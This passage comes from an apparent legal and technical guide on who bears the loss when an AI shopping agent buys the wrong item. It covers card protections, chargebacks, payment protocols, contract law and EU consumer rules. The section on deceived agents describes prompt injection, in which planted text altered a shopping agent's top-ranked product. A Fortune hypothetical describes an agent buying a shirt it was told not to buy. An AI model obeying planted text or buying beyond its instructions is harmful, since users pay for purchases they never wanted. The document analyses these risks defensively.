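The protection would cover the full price and other reasonable charges the cardholder directly incurs because of the error, possibly including return postage. American Express may reject claims based on subjective or unverifiable wishes, such as "best" or "really nice", so a request for "a good espresso machine" probably would not qualify, but one for "a 110-volt espresso machine under $400" should.

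This protection goes well beyond a chargeback, because the merchant need not have done anything wrong. However, American Express does not appear to have put it into effect by early December 2026. The outline terms state that full terms will follow, and they allow changes at any time. *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* (Apetrei, 2026), published on 4 December, reported that purchases through the wallet keep the card's existing benefits and protections, subject to their terms, but did not mention Agent Purchase Protection.

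The outcome depends on what "purchase intent" means. In the American version of Case A, Maya asks for a 110-volt machine but approves a screen showing a 220-volt one. American Express should pay if her intent is the original request, because the purchase doesn't match it. If her intent is the order she approved, she gets nothing, because the agent bought exactly what she authenticated.

The developer kit offers some support for the first reading. One of its services captures the cardholder's intent, and a separate service supplies basket details for checks and disputes. That separation would make little sense if the intent were always the approved basket. But the intent must also be authenticated, and in ChatGPT Wallet the security check comes when the user approves the items, total and card. The user's original request in the chat may never be checked this way.

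Nilson Report's *Amex to Protect Cardholders Against AI Agent Errors* links agent errors to future purchases in which the agent pays without a second approval. Its examples include the wrong item, size, colour or merchant. The protection fits purchases without a second approval best, because the authenticated instruction comes first and no later approval contradicts it. American Express could state in the full terms whether the protection also covers purchases that the user approves one by one.

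It is also unclear who would ultimately pay. If the merchant accepts the return, it refunds the money and loses the sale. If the merchant refuses, American Express would compensate the cardholder, but the outline terms leave open whether American Express could recover the money from the merchant or the agent provider. Suresh raises the same concern on behalf of merchants.

### Maya's cases under the network rules

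The table applies the ordinary Visa and Mastercard rules to Maya's original cases in the euro area, assuming both sides follow the procedure correctly.

| Case | Ground for a chargeback | Who is left with the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A: the screen shows 110 volts | None, unless she can return the machine | Maya |
| B: the screen omits the voltage | "Not as described", if the shop misdescribed the machine | The merchant if it did, otherwise Maya |
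| C: the merchant takes €430 instead of €380 | Wrong amount | Nobody; the merchant returns the extra €50 |
| D: the shop is a fake | Goods not received | The fake shop's acquirer, if the fraudster has gone |

In Case B, as with her legal rights, Maya bears the loss if the shop stated the voltage and the agent left it out. Her claim is stronger if the shop left the voltage out of the product listing it sent the agent, especially if the shop was selling to customers in a country where the machine cannot work.

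The chargeback in Case C covers only the difference between the two amounts. A customer who wants the whole €430 back would have to rely on payment law.

The network rules help Maya most in Case D. European payment law would usually treat the €380 as authorised and leave her without a refund, but a chargeback for missing goods does not depend on whether she authorised the payment. She only needs to show that she paid and nothing arrived. The issuer recovers the money from the fake shop's acquirer, which will try to take it from the shop. If the shop's account is empty, the acquirer bears the loss, which seems reasonable because it accepted the fraudster as a customer. Maya would not have had a chargeback if the agent had paid by bank transfer.

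A standing instruction makes the result less certain. If the agent buys the 110-volt machine without asking, Maya can say that she never approved that order, and her bank might accept a fraud claim. The issuer would then bear the loss if it had authenticated the payment in a way that shifts liability. Otherwise the merchant would bear it, even though it delivered what the agent ordered. The merchant could contest the claim by showing that Maya had allowed the agent to buy kitchen appliances for up to €400. Suresh calls such disputes a coin flip when there is no signed record of the user's instructions, though issuers tend to side with the cardholder.

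## What do agent payment protocols prove about an approval?

An agent payment protocol can prove that a particular key signed an order for particular goods at a particular price, but not that the user read the order or that the agent understood the request. The signed records therefore help a user most when somebody changes the price after she approves, but they can hurt her when the agent picked the wrong product and she approved it.

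Agent payment protocols set the format of the messages that agents, merchants and payment firms exchange. Google announced one of the most detailed, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025 and later contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. The alliance is using AP2 as a starting point for a formal standard.

AP2's signed records are called mandates. Davis Wright Tremaine described an early version that recorded the user's instructions in an "Intent Mandate" and the order in a "Cart Mandate". The current version, 0.2, has a *checkout mandate* for the goods and a *payment mandate* for the money. Each can be *closed*, covering one finished order, or *open*, setting limits within which the agent may complete an order later.

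### When the user approves the order

AP2 relies on two standard tools, digital signatures and hashes. A signer creates a *digital signature* with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A *hash* is a short code computed from a document, and changing even one character of the document changes the hash.

If Maya is present to approve the espresso machine, AP2's example flow runs roughly as follows:

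1. Her agent fills a basket at the shop.
2. The shop signs the finished basket, which AP2 calls the checkout.
3. The agent chooses a card from her wallet and drafts both mandates.
4. An approval screen shows her their contents and checks her face or fingerprint. AP2 calls this screen a *trusted surface* and requires it to be ordinary software, without a language model.
5. After she approves, the trusted surface signs both mandates.
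6. The agent sends the payment mandate to the wallet, which checks it and issues a payment token. The card network may check it too.
7. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the shop, which checks that the mandate matches its current basket and starts the payment.
8. The shop's payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this basket. The shop and the processor then return signed receipts.

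In simplified form, the records for Case A, in which the screen shows the wrong voltage, would look like this:

| Record | Contents | Signer | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | The shop; one espresso machine, model EM-110, 110 volts; €380; delivery and returns terms | The shop | The shop, against its current basket |
| Closed checkout mandate | The signed checkout and its hash | Maya's key or the agent provider's | The shop |
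| Closed payment mandate | Payee: the shop; amount: €380; Maya's card; the same hash | The same key | The wallet, the network if it takes part, and the shop's processor |

The shared hash ties the payment to this basket, so someone who steals the payment mandate cannot use it to buy something else. It also keeps the order fairly private, because a wallet that receives only the payment mandate receives the shop and the amount but cannot recover the voltage from the hash.

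None of these records includes Maya's request for a 220-volt machine. AP2 treats a user's conversation with the agent as private information to protect, which is reasonable, since a shop has no good reason to read it. But the request is her main evidence that the agent made a mistake.

### When the agent buys alone

If Maya wants the agent to buy while she is asleep, she approves open mandates instead. AP2's overview requires the agent first to repeat back what it thinks she wants, and she confirms this with a biometric or similar check. The open mandates might contain:

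- **Checkout:** one machine, model EM-220, from either of two named shops.
- **Payment:** no more than €400, to one of those shops, and only for a basket that the checkout mandate covers.

Both open mandates also include the agent's public key, so no other software can use them, and AP2 recommends that they expire as soon as the task allows. When the agent finds the machine, the shop signs a basket as before. The agent then signs closed mandates with its own key and sends them with Maya's open ones. The wallet checks the amount and the payee against her limits, and the shop checks the items.

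AP2's built-in limits do not include voltage. They identify acceptable goods by product code and title, so the agent has to turn "a 220-volt espresso machine" into a list of models before Maya signs anything. If the agent lists EM-110 by mistake, the purchase will pass every later check. Maya still has to catch the error herself before she signs, perhaps from a product code.

Developers can add new kinds of limit, and one for voltage would be easy to define. But a shop whose software does not recognise a limit must treat it as failed. The shop can then ask the user to come back and approve the order themselves. That is safe, but it means the agent cannot complete the order while the user is asleep.

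An attacker could also try to make the agent use one permission twice, buying a machine from each shop. AP2 forbids the agent from presenting the same open mandate again unless it has received a signed rejection of the first attempt. Wallets and networks may block overlapping orders but do not have to. If Maya ended up with two machines, the records would show two completed orders under a permission for one, which is much better evidence than two card charges.

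### Whose key signed for Maya?

AP2 allows two ways to sign a user's approval. In the first, an outside issuer, such as a bank, gives Maya a digital credential, and she approves the mandates with the key attached to it. In the second, the agent provider shows her the screen and then signs with its own key. Shops and wallets accept that signature because they trust the provider to have obtained her consent. AP2's sample open mandates carry a key labelled as the agent provider's.

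The difference matters if Maya denies having approved anything. AP2's documents call the resulting evidence "non-repudiable", meaning that the signer cannot plausibly deny having signed. But with the provider's key, the signer is the provider, so the mandate is closer to a signed statement by the provider that Maya approved. The provider may have an interest in saying that she did, because she could otherwise blame its software. A bank that has to prove authorisation under PSD2 would have stronger evidence if the signature came from a key that only Maya controls.

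A provider that signs with its own key must prevent the agent from using that key. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could produce approvals that look exactly like Maya's.

### What the screen showed

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* states that after the dispute checks succeed, the mandates can serve as "evidence as to what the user, and each role saw". That claim is too strong for the user, because the mandates prove only what somebody signed, and the screen may have shown less.

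AP2 requires the trusted surface to display the contents of the mandates, but it doesn't prescribe a layout or a minimum level of detail. In one of its examples, the agent's request contains two objects. The first supplies the text for the confirmation screen: the merchant's name, the total and a small table of items (a pet rabbit for $150). The second contains the two mandates to sign, neither of which includes the display text. The request does name a hashing method for the display text, so a firm that kept the text could probably prove later what it was.

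This is the difficulty in Case B, where the screen showed only "espresso machine". Maya's position depends on that screen, which the record is least likely to preserve. If the shop's signed basket lists 110 volts, anyone who later reads the checkout mandate will conclude that she approved a 110-volt machine, although the screen left out the voltage and she never had the chance to notice it. If the basket also contains only "espresso machine" and a product code, the mandate settles very little, and the dispute depends on what the shop's website stated that day.

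In Case A, the record hurts Maya's claim. The screen displayed the voltage, the signed basket includes it, and she approved. She would have had to admit this even without the record, but a shop that can attach a signed mandate in seconds will contest more small chargebacks, so she may lose refunds she used to get by default. The Universal Commerce Protocol, a companion standard that covers baskets and orders, describes the checkout mandate as proof that "protects business" and the payment mandate as proof that "protects funds".

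Case C is where Maya benefits. Both the payment mandate and the basket the shop signed show €380, so the shop cannot plausibly claim that the price was always €430. The processor should have refused to take the extra €50. If it didn't, Maya can easily prove the overcharge to the bank with the mandate.

A fake shop, as in Case D, can sign a basket as easily as a real one. Its signature would give Maya good evidence of what the shop promised and failed to deliver, but no advance warning that the shop was fake.

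### Valid records from a deceived agent

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants text that an agent mistakes for instructions, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. If planted text makes the agent choose a bad product, they rely on the signed limits to cap the damage. Maya's open mandates would limit the agent to one model, two shops and €400. A long list of acceptable products would make the limits much looser, even with the same €400 maximum.

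When Maya approves each order, there are no advance limits to check, so her own review is the remaining protection against a bad choice. AP2 essentially relies on the user signing the checkout to stop an agent from inventing product details and buying the wrong thing.

Security researchers found that simple planted text could change the product ranked first by a shopping agent built on an early version of AP2. A basket chosen that way would still carry a genuine signature from the shop and, if the user approved it, one for her. The cryptography works as designed, but it protects the order only from changes made after the product is chosen, and the attack happens before then.

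Wagman makes the same point about ordinary errors and adds that a signature cannot show that the agent was free of outside incentives. If a shop had paid the agent provider to rank its machine first, every record in the table above would look the same.

### A token with a spending cap

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe developed, records much less. Its main safeguard is a payment token that works only within an "allowance". For Maya's machine, the allowance would contain roughly this:

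| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Reason | One-time purchase |
| Merchant | The shop |
| Checkout session | The shop's reference for this basket |
| Maximum amount | €380 |
| Expiry | A date and time, perhaps 15 minutes later |

The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* defines no fields for the product or for the user's request or signature. The session reference can be matched to a basket only through the shop's own systems. This record is good evidence that the agent had permission to spend up to €380 at this shop, but weak evidence of what Maya thought she was buying.

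The token is still useful in Case C because it should fail if the shop tries to take €430. But the token's limit does not have to match the price. If the agent provider entered Maya's €400 budget as the maximum, the shop could charge €400 for a €380 machine without exceeding it. European dynamic linking is stricter because it ties the authentication code to the exact amount.

In Cases A and B, the allowance would be the same for a 110-volt machine as for a 220-volt one, so it would not prove which one Maya asked for. The shop has no signed mandate to use against her, but it can still produce its order records, and she has no better proof of her request.

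The Agentic Commerce Protocol specification allows the sender to sign its requests but does not require it. *ACP — Agentic Commerce Protocol*, by the payment vendor xpay, lists refunds and disputes among the matters the protocol leaves out. The business remains the "merchant of record", the seller responsible for the order, so complaints about the goods go to it as usual.

### Mastercard's chain of signatures

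Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, is closer to AP2 and can work with it. According to the draft in Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), it links up to three layers of signed records:

- **Identity.** The firm that supplies the card credential signs a record linking the user's card to a key on her device. It lasts about a year.
- **Approval.** The user's device signs either the final order, in a record that lasts about 15 minutes, or a set of limits, which lasts between 24 hours and 30 days.
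- **Execution.** If the user set limits, the agent signs the final order with its own key. This record lasts about five minutes and has one part for the network and another for the merchant.

A key on Maya's device signs the approval, so the agent provider cannot simply sign for her. The signature is therefore better evidence of who approved the transaction than AP2's provider-key method gives, though it is no better as evidence of what she noticed.

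The draft has the same problem with voltage. Software can check the amount, payee and merchant at the time of purchase, but product name, brand, colour and size only "provide informational context". If a user asks for size 42 shoes and the agent buys size 38, the purchase could pass those checks even though size was what mattered to her. An approved list of specific items could help, but only if the agent listed the right shoes.

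In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Mastercard's chief digital officer, Fourez (2026), writes that the record captures the consumer's specific instructions and that merchants can confidently fulfil orders recorded this way. For purchases that the user approves one by one, the draft describes a narrower record, in which the approval layer contains the final basket and payment values. In Case A, Maya's recorded "intent" would be the 110-volt machine.

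Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 defines how consent is shared and Verifiable Intent defines how it is proved. He says a dispute depends on what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. These are good questions for a purchase under a standing instruction, but because Maya approved the machine, the answers all favour the shop.

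### Stablecoin payments with no chargeback

x402 is a protocol for paying over the web, usually in *stablecoins*, which are cryptocurrencies designed to keep the value of an ordinary currency such as the dollar. When an agent requests something that costs money, the seller's server replies with the web's "402 Payment Required" code, a price and an address for the money. The agent's software signs a transfer of that amount. The seller, or a firm acting for it, checks the signature and submits the transfer to a blockchain.

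For a fixed-price payment, the signature covers the recipient and the exact amount, so the shop cannot take €430 on a signature for €380, and Case C could hardly arise. In the other cases, Maya would be worse off than with a card. She has no issuer to complain to and no acquirer to take the money back from. Once the transfer settles, she gets a refund only if the recipient sends one. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze funds, but they generally do so for suspected crime or under a court order, not because an item has the wrong voltage.

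Google has published a sample in which an agent uses AP2 mandates and pays through x402 while the user is absent. Combining the two would give Maya a signed record of the basket to show a court or the shop, but it would not give anyone the power to reverse the payment.

### Do the protocols say who pays?

None of these protocols allocates the loss from a mistaken purchase.

| Protocol | What it ties together | Position on liability |
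|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Basket, amount, payee, card and a signed approval | Offers "supporting evidence that helps payment networks establish accountability and liability principles" |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Merchant, basket reference, maximum amount and expiry | No rule in its payment specification |
| Verifiable Intent | Card, device, approval and final order | Calls dispute liability "ambiguous"; puts dispute resolution and legal compliance out of scope |
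| x402 | Recipient and amount | No rule and no built-in dispute procedure |

This is partly a sensible division of work, because a technical standard cannot overrule payment law or a network's dispute rules. Wagman suspects that self-interest also plays a part, since the companies writing these standards all benefit when their systems work together, but each would prefer somebody else to bear the loss. Representatives from Mastercard and Visa chair the FIDO Alliance payments group that is developing the new specifications.

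The choice of protocol may still affect who wins a dispute, because it determines what each side can prove. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will prevail. A user could therefore have a signed basket as evidence for one purchase and only a token's spending cap for the next, without having chosen either.

### Who keeps the records?

Under AP2, the agent or the merchant may be able to supply the checkout mandate in a dispute. The agent, wallet, network or merchant's processor may be able to supply the payment mandate. The specification leaves open how long they must keep these records and how anyone would request them. It notes that an automatic way to retrieve the checkout mandate would be very useful, but version 0.2 does not include one.

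Maya is not on either list. The signed receipts go to her agent, so in practice she depends on the agent provider, which is also the company she might want to blame. The shop may have an incomplete copy of an open mandate, because AP2 protects her privacy by having the agent reveal only the parts the shop needs. If Maya approved three machines, the shop might see only the one it sold.

In Europe, she can also use the General Data Protection Regulation to ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about her, and the company normally has a month to reply. That data should include a mandate linked to her purchase and her chat with the agent. The right covers only what the company still has, so she should ask early. In the United States, a bank that rejects a debit-card dispute must, on request, give the customer copies of the documents it relied on. Those would include a mandate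 the bank used to reject her dispute, but not a chat log it never saw.

Even complete records may not be linked to each other. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), a Fortune article by the researcher Aashis Luitel, describes a hypothetical case in which a user tells an agent to find a shirt but not buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The retailer has a valid order, the agent provider has the instruction, and the payment firm has the charge. All three records are accurate, but nothing links the charge to the task.

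Luitel proposes that the provider preserve the original request, convert it into limits that other companies' systems can enforce, and have the user approve those limits before the agent starts. Maya's evidence would then include "220 volts", which is missing from the records of her individual approvals. She might still lose her claim against the shop or the bank in Case A, but she could show that the agent departed from her request.

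The AI AGENT Act, a bill US Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents with delegated access to users' accounts to keep real-time records of what they do. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop standards for verifying a user's permission and keeping auditable records. Luitel points out that the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence across the different companies' systems. Until someone requires one, a user who wants to prove what an approval screen left out may need a screenshot, which few people take before approving.

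## Is the user bound by the purchase, and can it be undone?

A user is normally bound by a purchase she approved, even if her agent chose the wrong product. In the EU and Britain, however, a consumer who buys goods online can usually withdraw within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. If the agent ordered the wrong espresso machine, the user then loses little more than the return postage. The right to withdraw does not cover accommodation booked for particular dates, so a mistaken booking of a non-refundable hotel room can cost her the whole price.

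A bank refund or chargeback reverses the payment but does not end the contract. If the sale is valid, the shop can still claim the price from the user.

### Why the agent's act counts as the user's

Software is not a legal person and cannot be a party to a contract, so the law generally attributes what it does to the person who uses it. The main text in the United States is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

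Under section 14, two "electronic agents" (programs that act without human review) can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing. A program and a person can also form one if the person knows, or has reason to know, that her action will make the program complete the deal. Maya's tap on "approve" fits the second rule fairly well, because the shop's side is automated and she knows the order will go through.

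The official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool, and generally make the user of a tool responsible for its results. They treat a computer that reorders stock automatically like an employee who emails an order with permission. But an employee who exceeds her actual authority binds her employer only if she has apparent authority. The tool theory is harsher than this law on human agents because a tool has no authority to exceed, so the user is bound even when the electronic agent ignores the user's instructions.

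The drafters foresaw that AI might one day let programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and the comments allow courts to adapt the definition. A user whose agent did something bizarre could rely on that comment, but it would help her less if she had approved the order herself.

When a machine is bought overnight under a standing instruction, section 14 suggests that there is a contract even if the payment is unauthorised. Maya could therefore get a refund from her bank and still owe the shop.

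### Does an approval screen remove the defence of mistake?

Section 10 of the Act protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's program. Suppose Maya orders from a shop's website herself and types 10 machines instead of 1. She can undo the order if the website gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error and she has not used or benefited from the machines. She must also notify the shop promptly once she learns of the error and take reasonable steps to return the machines. The shop's terms cannot remove this right.

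A shop can avoid the special protection by adding what the comments call a "confirmation screen", which repeats the order before it goes through. The general law of mistake then applies instead. An approval screen looks much the same, so a shop could argue that Maya lost the special protection when she tapped "approve".

In the American version of Case A, where Maya wanted 110 volts and the screen showed 220, the shop would win mostly because section 10(2) covers only errors made by individuals. The comments leave a program's own errors to the general law of mistake unless the parties had agreed on a procedure for detecting them. Maya therefore has no section 10 defence for the agent's choice of the wrong voltage. She could argue that approving the machine was her own error, but the screen gave her a chance to catch it.

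The shop's argument is much weaker in Case B. The comments describe a screen that sets out everything the individual initially approved. Maya first asked for a particular voltage, and a screen that shows only "espresso machine" gives her no chance to notice that the voltage is wrong. The section also refers to an opportunity provided by the *other* party's program, while the approval screen comes from her own agent provider. If the shop's checkout showed the voltage only to the agent, a court would have to decide whether that counts as giving an individual the opportunity.

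Even if she wins that argument, she has to show that the error was hers rather than the agent's. Otherwise she must rely on the general law of mistake, which rarely undoes a sale when only one side was mistaken. She would usually have to show that the seller knew of the mistake, had reason to know of it or caused it, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. A shop has no reason to suspect a mistake in an order for one espresso machine, but it should ask about an order for 400 to be delivered to a flat.

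### Whose knowledge counts when machines trade?

Deciding what the other side knew is harder when it also acted through a program. The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2, a trading firm, used automated software. In April 2017 a fault cut the exchange off from outside prices, and it began closing some customers' positions at whatever prices were available. B2C2's software, which used an extreme fallback price when market data ran short, sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

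Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that a majority of the judges held Quoine liable for reversing the trades. Because a program knows nothing, the majority looked at what its programmer knew. Under the test described in WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, the programmer must have known, or be treated as having known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the program's offer, and must have acted to take advantage of that mistake. Anything the programmer learned after writing the program but before the contract was made also counts.

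B2C2's programmer did not have actual knowledge of a mistake, according to Asia Law Network. The court also held that the error was a mistaken assumption about how the platform worked, which does not trigger the doctrine. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented, reasoning that any reasonable trader would have recognised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

Maya in Case A is like the customers who lost, because she wrongly assumed that her agent would follow her instructions. The shop's offer was clear, and many people might knowingly buy a 110-volt machine, for example because they are moving to America. The result would differ if a shop sold an empty box for €380 and worded the listing so that agents took it for the machine, because the shop would know that only a mistaken buyer would accept.

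The same reasoning can work against the user. Suppose a shop accidentally lists a €3,800 machine for €38. If the agent buys it alone, Maya can argue that nobody on her side knew about the error. If she approves the order before the contract exists, a court can consider what she knew when she tapped, and she may lose both that defence and the bargain.

*Quoine* concerned deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same inputs. An AI agent may choose different machines on different days for the same request, so its programmer's intentions reveal much less about any particular purchase. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines how the doctrine might apply to such systems when no human is involved. When Maya approves each order, a court can at least examine what she knew.

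### Model rules for unexpected purchases

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It is a template that binds nobody until a country enacts it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action according to any procedure the parties have agreed on. If they have not agreed on one, it attributes the action to the person who uses the system to carry it out. An unexpected outcome alone does not prevent attribution.

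The accompanying guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) lists factors that help identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. For a shopping agent, these factors mostly point to Maya, though the agent provider also has considerable control. The guide leaves open any claim she may have against the provider.

Article 8 limits the consequences of unexpected actions, but countries can choose whether to adopt it. The other party may not rely on an action if both of these conditions hold:

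- The person to whom the law attributes the action could not reasonably have expected it.
- The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that this person did not expect it.

Maya fails the second condition in Cases A and B because the shop cannot tell that she wanted a different voltage. She may not meet the first condition either, since shopping agents are known to make mistakes and, in Case A, she saw the wrong machine before the order went through. Article 8 is most useful for the order of 400 machines, where the quantity alone should alert the shop to a possible mistake.

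The European Law Institute (ELI), an association of lawyers and academics, has drafted rules specifically for consumers. Its fellows adopted them on 15 April 2025, according to *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). They are not law either. *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) explains that Article 6 requires the supplier of a digital assistant to let the consumer confirm or object to what the assistant does, or opt out entirely. Article 22 limits the attribution of the assistant's actions to the consumer when the assistant departs from reasonable expectations.

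Unlike UNCITRAL's Article 8, the summary of Article 22 does not mention what the shop knew, so a shop that did nothing wrong could bear the loss. Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, raised this concern about fairness to traders at the webinar, where Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission also warned that some provisions might go too far and undermine innovation.

Articles 6 and 22 also have opposing effects for someone in Maya's position. The confirmation step keeps her in control, but once she has confirmed a 110-volt machine, it is harder to say the purchase defied her expectations. The European Law Institute is now working with UNCITRAL on standard contract terms for automated purchases, in a project that runs until March 2027, according to its *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*.

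### Who must press the order button?

Under Article 8 of the EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, an online shop must ensure that the consumer explicitly acknowledges that the order creates a duty to pay. If she orders by pressing a button, its label must be "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. If the shop breaks this rule, the consumer is not bound. Britain has the same rule in its Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013.

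When Maya buys through an agent, she may tap "approve" on the agent provider's screen, after which the agent presses "buy now" in the shop's checkout. The directive was written for a person who approves and buys in one step.

If the agent's click counts as the user's, a correctly labelled checkout button satisfies the rule. The European Law Institute's *ELI Interim Report on EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision Making* starts from the principle that everything a digital assistant does is attributed to the consumer who deployed it, and pairs this with design duties that keep the consumer in control. The opposing view is that the rule exists to make a human notice that the next click costs money, which a label read only by software does not do. The shop would then depend on the approval screen, which it did not design, to give the user that notice.

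The wording of that screen could decide the case. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice considered a hotel's €2,240 claim against a guest who had reserved rooms on Booking.com by clicking a button labelled "complete booking" and never arrived. The court held that only the words on the button count, not the rest of the page. A button labelled "Pay €380" should pass this test, but "Approve" is less certain, even if the price appears just above it.

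National courts will probably hesitate to release everyone who shops through an agent, because users could then keep the good purchases and reject the bad ones at any time. When the user has approved the price with a face scan, courts seem more likely to attribute the purchase to the user than to release them. The consumer's argument is stronger under a standing instruction, because no person acknowledged that particular duty to pay.

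### When the agent reads the product page

Online shops must also clearly and prominently tell consumers the main characteristics and total price of the goods directly before they order. The ELI's interim report proposes that this duty should stay the same when a consumer uses a digital assistant, even one that can gather information for itself. It also suggests that shops provide the information in machine-readable form.

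This does not settle what happens when the shop gives the agent the voltage and the agent leaves it off the screen, as may have happened in Case B. The shop has probably done its duty, because it cannot control another company's screen, but it has not if it left the voltage off its own page.

Maya may also have a claim about the machine itself. Under the EU's Sale of Goods Directive of 2019, goods must be fit for the normal uses of goods of their type. A shop that sells household appliances in the euro area will have some trouble defending a machine that does not work there. A departure from the normal standard is excused only if the shop specifically informs the consumer of the departure and she "expressly and separately" accepts it, so disclosing the voltage is not enough.

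That could help her even in Case A, because approving the whole order with one tap is not a separate acceptance of the voltage. The shop's best reply is that a 110-volt machine is a different type of product and is fit for 110-volt sockets. It would be convincing from a specialist in imported appliances, but less so from an ordinary kitchen shop. If Maya wins, the shop must first offer a repair or replacement at its own expense, and refund her if it cannot provide either.

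British law is less generous to consumers on this point. A seller is not responsible for a defect in quality that it specifically drew to the consumer's attention before the sale. In Case B, a British court might have to decide whether drawing the defect to her agent's attention is enough.

### Sending the machine back

Maya's easiest solution is to withdraw from the sale, since she does not have to prove that anyone made a mistake. The EU and British rules are nearly identical:

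1. She tells the shop within 14 days of receiving the machine. Since June 2026, EU shops that sell online must also provide a withdrawal function on their website.
2. She sends the machine back within another 14 days.
3. The shop refunds the price and the cost of standard delivery within 14 days of her notice, but it can wait until it has the machine or proof that she posted it.

She normally pays for the return, but the shop must pay if it offered to or didn't tell her that she would have to. If posting the machine costs €15, that is her whole loss in Case A. If the agent chose express delivery, she also loses the extra it cost over the cheapest standard option.

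If the shop did not inform her of her right to withdraw, she has up to 12 extra months to use it. If the shop showed this information only to her agent, the attribution principle suggests that it did inform her.

Maya should check the voltage on the label before she plugs the machine in. A consumer who withdraws must compensate the shop for any loss of value caused by handling the goods more than necessary to check what they are and how they work. If the heating element burns out, that compensation could use up most of her refund. She could argue that plugging in an espresso machine is the obvious way to test it, but the shop would point to the voltage printed on the back.

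The right has exceptions, including goods made to the buyer's specifications, food that spoils quickly, and sealed hygiene products that the buyer has opened. Buyers also lose the right for digital content once the download begins, if they agreed to the download starting and acknowledged that they would lose the right. An agent might tick that box without the user seeing it, just as it might accept a shop's returns terms.

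American law gives buyers no general right to withdraw from an online purchase. If Maya is in the United States, she depends on the shop's returns policy, or on a chargeback if the shop accepts the return but doesn't refund her.

### A hotel booked for the wrong month

Suppose Maya asks for three nights in Lisbon in June, and the agent finds a non-refundable room for €380. The screen shows the hotel, the price and "12–15 July". She approves the booking and notices the wrong month ten minutes later.

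She made much the same mistake as with the espresso machine and discovered it sooner, but she has no right to withdraw. Both EU and British law exclude accommodation, car rental, catering and leisure services for a specific date or period. The exclusion protects businesses that set capacity aside and may not be able to resell it. This reason is weak when someone cancels ten minutes after booking months ahead, but the exclusion has no grace period. Buyers of plane and train tickets have no right to withdraw either.

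| | Espresso machine | Hotel room |
|---|---|---|
| Price | €380 | €380 |
| Error on the screen | 110 volts instead of 220 | July instead of June |
| Right to withdraw | 14 days after delivery | None |
| Likely loss if she acts at once | About €15 for postage | Up to €380 |

She should still contact the hotel immediately, since many hotels will change a date as a courtesy. Even if it refuses, she may not be bound if the button's label did not make the duty to pay clear, because the order-button rule applies to hotels too.

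National law on mistake could also help her, but it varies. English law, like Singapore's, generally requires the hotel to have known about her mistake. German law can let her cancel if she believed she was approving June, but she must act without undue delay and compensate the hotel for what it lost by relying on the booking, which may be nothing after ten minutes. The German rule can therefore help a user who misread the dates, but not one who approved the screen with no idea what it said, because that user made no mistake in this sense.

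Goodwin's lawyers describe a similar problem with flights. An agent books a connection that meets every instruction but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The traveller could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition. Goodwin's lawyers ask whether the agent provider should make users review the merchant's terms before each purchase. That would reduce the risk but make the product less attractive. A sensible compromise would be to interrupt the user only when a purchase is final, and to display "no refund" as prominently as the price.

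### The Digital Fairness Act and British enforcement

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a directly applicable regulation that would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices. Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after entry into force, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). A companion directive would amend the Consumer Rights Directive.

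Article 10 of the proposal would prohibit any trader from designing an online interface likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. This could apply to an agent provider's approval screen, for example if it hid the refund terms behind a link. Whether the ban would cover a shop page that misleads only software is less clear. It might, because it also extends to interfaces that otherwise distort consumers' economic behaviour, and a consumer whose agent was tricked has still bought the wrong thing. The ELI recommended explicit protection against the manipulation of digital assistants. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) lists protection in relation to AI agents among the matters that still need consideration.

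Since April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide, without going to court, that a business has broken the main consumer rules, fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and order it to compensate customers. These powers cover traders generally, so the authority can use them against an agent provider with a misleading approval screen as well as a shop with a misleading page. It is unlikely to act over a single espresso machine purchase, but it could act against a screen design that misleads thousands of people.

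### Maya's cases as contracts

The table assumes that Maya bought from an ordinary shop in the euro area and has not used the machine.

| Case | Is she bound? | How can she undo the sale? |
|---|---|---|
| A: the screen shows 110 volts | Yes | She can withdraw and pay the postage, or argue that the machine is unfit for normal use |
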